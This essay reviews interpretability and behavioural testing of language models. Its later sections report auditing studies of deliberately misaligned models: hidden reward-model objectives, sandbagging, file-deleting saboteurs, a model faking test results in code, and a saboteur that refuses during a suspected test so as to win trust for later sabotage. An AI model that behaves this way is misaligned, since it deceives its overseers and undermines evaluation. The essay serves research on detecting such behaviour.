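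Other tools have kept working when the design changed. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV: steering vectors, a method for reading a model's provisional prediction from its middle layers, and probes that recover the right answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. The results largely matched those from transformers. These tools need only layers of activations, which most neural networks have. The Newformer argument is therefore strong against explanations based on particular attention heads, but weaker against mechanistic analysis in general.

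Researchers can test a behavioural description on any model that reads and writes text, but that favours behavioural descriptions less than it seems to, because the description may be false for some models. The word-overlap rule, for example, described BERT much better than GPT-4. Holtzman and colleagues argue that very general behaviours, such as copying from the prompt, are unlikely to disappear while developers train models to imitate human text. That is plausible for copying, but many failures are much more specific.

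### A behaviour as a rule that predicts outputs

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that takes an input and predicts some feature of the model's output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. A good rule removes a lot of uncertainty about the output. They measure this with mutual information:

$$I(Y;B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B)$$

$Y$ is the model's output and $B$ is the rule's prediction. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before we know the rule's prediction, and $H(Y \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

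Suppose a model labels 100 sentence pairs as "entailment" or "not entailment", and someone proposes that it follows the word-overlap rule. These numbers are made up:

| | Model answers "entailment" | Model answers "not entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first | 45 | 5 |
| Some word does not | 5 | 45 |

The model gives each answer half the time, so without the rule the uncertainty is 1 bit per pair. With the rule, the odds are 9 to 1 and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits per pair.

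The result depends on which inputs are used. In HANS, every pair meets the word-overlap condition, so the rule always predicts "entailment". It would match more than nine in ten of BERT's answers but provide 0 bits of information about them, because its prediction never changes. Researchers therefore have to state which inputs a rule is meant to cover. If they weight every possible string of text equally, most of the inputs are gibberish, and a rule that still predicts well comes close to a full account of the mechanism.

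A perfect copy of the model would predict every output of a deterministic model without explaining anything. To exclude such cases, Holtzman and colleagues look for the rule that minimises

$$|C(B)| + \alpha\,H(Y \mid B)$$

where $|C(B)|$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy counts against brevity. If the word-overlap rule takes 50 bits to write, it beats having no rule once $\alpha$ is above about 94, since $50/0.53 \approx 94$. A copy of the model would be far too long.

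This gives "describing behaviour" a clear meaning, and it suits findings like the reversal curse, which can be stated in one sentence and predicts many wrong answers. But a rule scores well if it predicts behaviour on the chosen inputs, regardless of why it does. Two rules can score equally well on those inputs and disagree on others, as in Luo and colleagues' logic task. Holtzman and colleagues want rules that carry over to new contexts, but the formula doesn't ensure that they will.

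### What benchmarks miss

Holtzman and colleagues accept that benchmarks are the best way to compare models across laboratories, but they object that benchmarks measure performance and rarely reveal new behaviour. For example, GPT-2 would summarise an article if someone typed "TL;DR" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after it. No benchmark score could have shown this. Researchers noticed it by reading what the model wrote, and then used benchmarks to test it.

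A score can also leave unclear which behaviour produced it. To summarise a news story, a model has to copy names it has never seen before. A low summarisation score shows that the summaries are poor, but not whether the model failed at copying or at something else. Holtzman and colleagues compare inferring behaviour from scores to working out a bicycle's gears from data on its performance.

They also imagine a model that can hide secret messages in its text while doing other tasks. A benchmark for secret messages would miss the main concern, which is what happens when the model combines this ability with its others. So they suggest treating behaviours as building blocks and testing them in combination with existing tasks.

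Their distinction between benchmarks and behaviour is less sharp in practice. Liu and colleagues, for example, discovered the "lost in the middle" pattern by scoring answers to a fixed set of questions.

Starting from a model's internals can mislead researchers too. Several teams noticed that the representations of words in large language models all point in roughly similar directions. They took this for a defect and tried to correct it without first establishing that it caused any failure. Later work suggested that the similarity may not limit what the models can express, and may even help.

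### From copying to induction heads

Holtzman and colleagues think the best case for starting with behaviour is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. In 2019, researchers observed that transformers copy unfamiliar names from earlier in a text. This led others to look for attention heads that do the copying, and then to the discovery of induction heads.

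Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token. An induction head makes "sat" the likely next word, with the help of another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head copies information from each word into the word after it. The activations at "sat" now record that the previous word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a word that followed an earlier "cat", and finds "sat".
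3. It copies "sat" towards the output, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

The process needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "sat" and the second "cat" share no information at the start, so the first layer has to create the link. The same steps work for words that never appeared together in training, so after "blick dax … blick", the head would make "dax" more likely.

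Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case circumstantial.

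This history supports Holtzman and colleagues only in part. Olsson and colleagues report that they first found induction heads by working out the mathematics of transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. That is a study of internals, even if earlier observations of copying helped suggest what to look for. Behaviour became more important when they turned to large models, whose weights were too complicated to analyse in the same way. There, they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

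Later work on in-context learning is better evidence that descriptions matter, because researchers cannot settle which mechanism explains the behaviour until they agree on which behaviour they mean. Olsson and colleagues used the term for the general fall in prediction error, while others use it for learning a specific task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples illustrate. Each kind of head could be the main cause of one form of in-context learning and a minor cause of the other.

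Researchers have observed copying in recurrent networks as well as transformers. Recurrent networks without attention cannot have induction heads, so a description of copying can still apply after a change of architecture even when the explanation of how it works does not.

### Believing a claim or just accepting it

Careful description matters even more when researchers attribute mental states to a model. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) examine attempts to determine from a model's activations whether it has beliefs. Typically, researchers give a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and train a probe to tell true ones from false ones. If the probe succeeds, and the information it detects also affects what the model writes, the researchers have a candidate for a belief.

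Friedman and Duede object that the same evidence would also fit acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. Belief and acceptance can both be consistent, influence behaviour and occur across many subjects. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see whether the model still relies on the claim.

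This distinction affects predictions about failure. A model that merely accepted a safety rule during testing would be more likely to drop it when the stakes changed than a model that believed the rule was right.

But the argument counts against testing in too few contexts, whichever method researchers use. They could vary the stakes and record a probe's output each time. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that someone might design suitable data for this, though they expect that to be a research project in itself. The model's own outputs are similarly ambiguous. If a model stops asserting a claim when the stakes rise, it may have only accepted the claim without believing it, or it may still believe the claim but be more cautious about asserting it.

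Friedman and Duede propose testing models while varying their training and standing instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools available, and the earlier conversation. In one study they describe, models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After debating or reading about the subject, the models shifted both their stated views and their choices. Testing a model in a fresh conversation may therefore poorly predict how it behaves in a long one.

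They also cite evidence that invented answers read more like stories than accurate ones do. A developer could use this to choose which answers to check without examining the model's internals, although this would also flag accurate answers that read like stories.

They recommend a "severe" test for each hypothesis, meaning one that the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. They accept that a result in one context may not hold in another, and regard the resulting slow progress as a strength because it discourages overconfidence. This approach is honest, but it gives a developer little help in predicting what a model will do in untested contexts.

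### Feathers and flight

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues criticised their field for recording and manipulating neurons without first analysing what the animal was doing. They cite David Marr, who wrote that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. Researchers can ask what feathers contribute once they know that birds fly by flapping their wings, but they might never guess that flight exists from an ostrich feather alone.

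Krakauer and colleagues' most convincing example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could use this difference by delaying the signal from each ear by different amounts and having some cells respond only when the two signals arrive together. Each cell would then represent one direction. Researchers later found much of this arrangement in the owl's brain, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that those researchers would have recognised it without Jeffress's proposal. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different circuit, so only the description of the task carried over to them.

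Krakauer and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and recorded the activity of others, but none of the methods came close to revealing the chip's design, which engineers already knew. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the "behaviour" was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. An engineer would have begun with what the chip has to do during a game, such as respond to the joystick and keep score.

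The parallel with AI is imperfect because researchers can record every activation in an open model, repeat an experiment exactly and undo any change, which makes searching the internals far more practical than in a brain. Krakauer and colleagues also hold that behavioural work should come first in most cases, though not all, and that interventions are still needed to test causes.

### A researcher changes direction

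Daniel Tan, who led the study of steering vectors by Tan, Chanin and colleagues, moved away from mechanistic work for related reasons. In the blog post *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Tan explains that this work had revealed little about the most important questions, such as what goals or beliefs a model has. Tan still considered the circuit for choosing between Mary and John the most interesting one found in a language model. Researchers could not agree on what a "feature" was, and Tan's own search for refusal circuits in a small Gemma model had found almost nothing. Companies were also surrounding their models with tools and other software that the study of a single transformer leaves out.

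Tan preferred work like Berglund and colleagues' on the reversal curse, which starts with a question about models in general and approaches it from several angles. A reader commented that such work finds useful rules about inputs and outputs but hardly concerns model internals. Tan agreed that "model internals" had been the wrong term for the goal. The same reader mentioned an argument by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, that the reversal curse is obvious to anyone who understands that field. That may be true, but Berglund and colleagues established the curse by scoring models' outputs.

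This is one person's account after six months of work, and Tan acknowledges that motivation and a lack of mentoring played a part. The remark about circuits was soon out of date, since Lindsey and colleagues published their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Tan's point about tools and surrounding software has held up better, because people increasingly use models as agents.

### Whose categories?

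Putting behaviour first assumes that researchers can divide it up correctly before they know what produces it. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki doubts this. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), he argues that neuroscientists inherited terms such as "attention" and "emotion" from philosophy and psychology, then looked for each one in the brain. If a team scanned people who were behaving greedily and found three active regions, other researchers could object that the test measured stinginess or selfishness, and nothing guarantees that any of these words corresponds to a distinct process in the brain. Buzsáki would start with patterns of brain activity and build a new vocabulary from them.

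AI researchers face the same risk. Friedman and Duede mention that probes of a model trained on the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the features by colour or by whose turn it was. Behavioural categories can mislead too. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same feature when adding 36 and 59 as when completing a citation to a journal, tasks most people would put in different categories. Only a study of the model's internals was likely to reveal that connection.

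Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that researchers can refine everyday terms. Linguists, for example, have broken "language" down into units such as syllables and phonemes, which a great deal of evidence supports. Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone really starts from the brain alone. It is natural to ask how an owl locates sounds, but very hard to ask what a group of cells is for with no behaviour in mind. They want evidence from behaviour and from the brain to count equally, so that either can correct the other. That fits the history of induction heads better than a strict order of investigation does.

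Even a sensible category can fail if the test for it is too narrow. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, describes prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. Researchers bred voles without the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, and in a standard test these voles preferred their partners as much as ordinary voles did. A later study found a clear deficit when the voles had spent only six hours with a partner instead of five days. Mothers without the receptor also lost about half their young, while ordinary mothers lost almost none. The first test was accurate for its own conditions but missed those in which the deficit appeared. Froemke adds that most behaviours have no formal theory like Jeffress's to suggest where to look.

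Being tested may itself be one of the conditions that affect an AI model's behaviour. Holtzman and colleagues count it as an advantage that a model responds to an input in the same way whatever the experimenter's reason for giving it. This is true of identical inputs, but test prompts often differ from ordinary ones. Friedman and Duede raise the possibility of a model detecting that it is being observed and changing its behaviour. Researchers could then describe its behaviour in tests perfectly and still miss a failure that doesn't appear in them.

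## Does looking inside find failures that tests miss?

A failure that no test triggers might still leave a trace in the model's activations. The best evidence on whether researchers can use such traces comes from studies that compare a method based on a model's internals with a simpler method on the same models. In some studies, researchers try to predict which answers will be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In others, one team hides a fault in a model and another team looks for it.

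### Predicting wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a question correctly, without an answer key for that question. The usual method uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. Another trains a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers added counterfactual simulation, which starts from a known mechanism and checks whether the model used it on the question being tested.

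In the task of choosing between Mary and John, for example, the model works out whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. The method then has four steps:

1. Use interventions on familiar sentences to find the part of the activations that carries this position.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and record that part.
3. Copy it into the model while it processes other sentences, with other names, that it is known to complete correctly.
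4. Measure how strongly the model now favours the name in the matching position.

If the copied part works reliably in other sentences, the model probably handled the new sentence in its usual way and got it right. Formally, the method estimates

$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[P(Y \mid V, B)\right]$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $V$ is the copied part and $B$ is everything else in the activations, which varies from sentence to sentence.

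The researchers altered five tasks in ten ways that made the model less accurate without changing the nature of the tasks. The table shows how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones in five of these tests, measured by AUC (guessing scores 0.5).

| Task | What changed | Confidence (best version) | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding if a price is within a range | Currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
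| Choosing between two names | Language of the names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU questions | Distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered tests, but on the unaltered questions, confidence or an ordinary probe beat it on three of the five tasks. Knowing the mechanism therefore helped mainly when the inputs changed. A comparison of two probes supports this. On names from another language, a probe trained on the activations that carry the position of the name had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the same kind of probe trained on activations at the end of the prompt.

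The method has a narrower use than its scores suggest. Someone has to find the mechanism first, and the researchers had only a rough idea of it for MMLU, which covers subjects as different as law and algebra. The method also has to be given each new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but doesn't list in advance the questions a model will get wrong. The researchers compared it with only one output-based method, which used the model's confidence. A developer could also ask each question in several wordings and distrust answers that change, which needs neither an answer key nor access to the weights.

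### A good sign that is not a cause

Huang and colleagues expected the parts of a model that cause its answers to be the best predictors. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that this isn't always necessary. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, a string was valid if it had as many closing brackets as opening ones and was also properly nested. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ count the opening and closing brackets up to position $j$ in a string of length $n$, the two conditions are

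$$o(n) = c(n) \qquad \text{and} \qquad o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

Every training string had both matching bracket counts and correct order, or neither, so a model could reach perfect accuracy by counting brackets and ignoring their order. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "())(", where the counts match but the third bracket has no opening bracket to close.

The researchers looked at attention only on ordinary strings. In some models, a head's attention differed between positions that broke the second condition and positions that didn't. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly rejected strings like "())(", as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that mostly rejected these strings had no such head.

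Knowing how a model had been trained was sometimes an even better guide. Li and colleagues built predictors from some of the models and tested them on the rest. A predictor that used only training settings, such as the number of layers, had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for one that used the attention heads. But when the test models had a combination of settings not found in the models used to build the predictors, the AUC fell to 0.54 for training settings and 0.73 for attention heads. The attention heads were therefore most useful for models unlike those already studied.

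Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, this should have made the models follow it less closely. Some models did, but others followed it more closely, even though their heads had attended to the positions that obeyed the rule on the unfamiliar strings. The heads in these models had therefore been making them less likely to follow the rule that their attention indicated. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, removing the heads whose attention indicated a rule had almost no effect.

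The two studies predict different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues predicted single answers, which depend on what the model has just computed. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model had learned. A by-product of learning the rule is enough for that, even if it doesn't cause the model to follow the rule.

The bracket experiment also casts doubt on a standard test of mechanisms. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the unfamiliar ones. A researcher who used only ordinary strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

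Anyone could have found out which rule a model followed by testing it on "())(", without looking at its attention. The internal sign would be valuable when nobody knows which input to try, but the researchers knew this one from the start.

### The trouble with "the keys"

An audit of GPT-2's internals pointed to a real failure but suggested the wrong explanation. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 sentences like the one about Mary and John, varying the object that one person gives the other. The model completed 79.7% correctly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then searched 24,576 sparse autoencoder features for those that were more active when the model failed.

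The top feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It responded almost only to sentences whose object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences (93%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). An obvious explanation was that the word activated an unrelated concept of encryption, which disrupted the choice of name.

That explanation failed all three of the researchers' checks:

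- Removing the feature from the activations should have helped, but accuracy on the "keys" sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- The model's raw activations predicted failure as well as the 100 best features did, with an AUC of 0.93 for each.
- With five different random samples of sentences, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature came top only once.

Unlike the behavioural finding, the mechanistic one did not last. The researchers removed only one feature in one layer, so another feature or an earlier layer may still explain the failure.

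The researchers didn't need the internals to predict the failures either. By their counts, a rule that predicts failure whenever the sentence mentions keys would have an AUC of 0.84, the same as the top feature. A table of errors by object would also have exposed the problem. But the features gave the researchers a reason to make that table, and earlier users of these sentences apparently had no such reason.

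### Looking for a hidden objective

Predicting errors on a known task is easier than finding a fault of an unknown kind. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, set up a game to test the harder task. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective involving reward models, which are programs that imitate human ratings and score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 odd biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes of any kind that include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases. The model began to exploit the other five as well, along with new ones described in a prompt. It had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and the researchers then trained it not to reveal this.

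Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature about the preferences of reward models | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Features, plus answers that the team began for the model | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Answers that the team began for the model, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
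| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features it activated. One of these features was also active on the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts the team had received. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's private notes, ending with roughly a reminder not to mention something. The model's continuations included references to reward models and an Oxford study, and those words would have led straight to the documents.

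The training data made the difference in the table's results, rather than access to internals. Every successful team found the invented documents, and Team 3 never used its access to the weights. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search for text similar in meaning to the sentence Team 1 used would have found the same documents. For some other prompts, only the features worked.

Every team that had the weights also had the training data, so we can't tell from the game how much the weights alone would have helped. The teams also differed in size and background. Reading the data may also have worked better than it would in practice, because the documents stated the secret outright. A real model is more likely to pick up an unwanted aim from many examples that don't describe it.

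### Fifty-six planted faults

A game with four teams is too small to compare tools, and people can't play it again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations. They made four versions for each behaviour, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

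The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the model. The best tools, which also used only the model's outputs, raised this to between 52% and 58%. In these tools, a second AI wrote a wide range of prompts that made the model behave unusually, for example by continuing raw text or writing the user's side of a conversation. Without the second AI, the same techniques gave no improvement, because the agent seldom used them well.

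Tools based on internals helped only with the easiest models. The table shows the average effect of five such tools, compared with conversation alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they taught the model to hide it | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Examples of not confessing | About zero |
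| Documents describing it | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.8 points |

Extra information can lower success because the agent has limited time and may follow a false lead. One tool steered the models towards honesty, and they often reported faults they didn't have. The agent's overall success rate with that tool was only 22.3%.

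Internal tools sometimes helped. With one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs through conversation and in eight when it used sparse autoencoder features, which drew its attention to government and regulation. But it found the bias in 15 runs when the second AI wrote the openings of the model's answers. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but when prompted to write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

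These results depend on the agent as well as the tools. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the features clearly pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A more capable agent might have discovered the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered the features in several stages, because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use directly.

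Questioning a model may be less effective when the fault is a missing ability. In the game described in Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them among ten models, but access to outputs alone was not enough to do so. Probes and sparse autoencoders later looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked during the game.

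### Faults that an average hides

Some failures don't show up in test scores but are obvious in the outputs. Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, but didn't teach them to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues mixed these with two harmless versions in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). An automated tester then produced about 2,100 conversations, without analysing the models' internals.

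A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated tester's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The tester had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost among thousands of other conversations, many with milder misbehaviour. Reading individual records solved the problem here, as it did for the grading fault in FailureScope.

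### Failures found by testing and then traced

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault might be more spread out. Emergent misalignment is closer to a natural fault, because nobody trains for the broad behaviour that results. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code.

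Betley and colleagues discovered this by testing. OpenAI researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training, and found several features related to badly behaved characters. Strengthening the most important one, which they called a "toxic persona", made a normal model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model give fewer.

The feature could also give earlier warning than the test score. When the researchers mixed a little bad data into good data, the feature became more active even in some models that still gave no malicious answers on the main test. But they knew which feature to watch only because earlier tests had exposed the failure, so a developer facing a different failure would not yet have a feature to monitor.

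Outsiders also cannot trace a behaviour when the model's weights are secret. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six leading models on 300 pairs of prompts, one neutral and one that pushed the model towards a particular kind of response. GPT-5 answered but declined to explain its reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts that asked for it, while the other five models never did this. Only OpenAI could look for the cause of this result, which was the study's most striking.

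Jalal-Kamali could examine Llama 3.3 because its weights are public. A probe on the model's activations predicted with 87% accuracy which of two kinds of response it was about to give. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations raised the rate of one kind of response from 0% to 86%, and removing that direction cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same size had no effect. With these controls, the results are good evidence that the direction is a cause of that kind of response in Llama, but they don't explain GPT-5's behaviour.

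### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Friedman and Duede suggested that a model might be able to tell tests from real use. If it can, running more tests may not reveal how it behaves outside testing.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves in a situation it takes to be a test, and recognises 99% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.05% of their tests, and after 1,000 tests there would still be a 61% chance that they had seen none. If the model recognised every test, they would never see any, however many tests they ran, so better tests would have to be harder to recognise.

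Treutlein and colleagues trained AI models to be saboteurs. A simulated employee ordered one of them to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing in a test might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. A score based only on its action would have counted this as good behaviour. The written reasoning exposed it, but a model trained to conceal its aims might not write them down. Treutlein and colleagues accept that saboteurs able to recognise tests might have escaped their audit.

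If researchers can find activations that represent "this is a test", they can suppress them and run the test again to see whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic did this for the safety report (system card) it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Suppressing some of these representations made the model misbehave more often, which suggests that the ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable.

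The check still relies on behavioural tests, since researchers have to score the model's outputs with and without the change. If misbehaviour doesn't increase, the model may be well behaved, or the researchers may not have found all the activations it uses to recognise the test. An increase is ambiguous too, because suppressing activations can damage a model in ways unrelated to tests. Suppressing random directions of the same size, as Jalal-Kamali did, would help rule that out.
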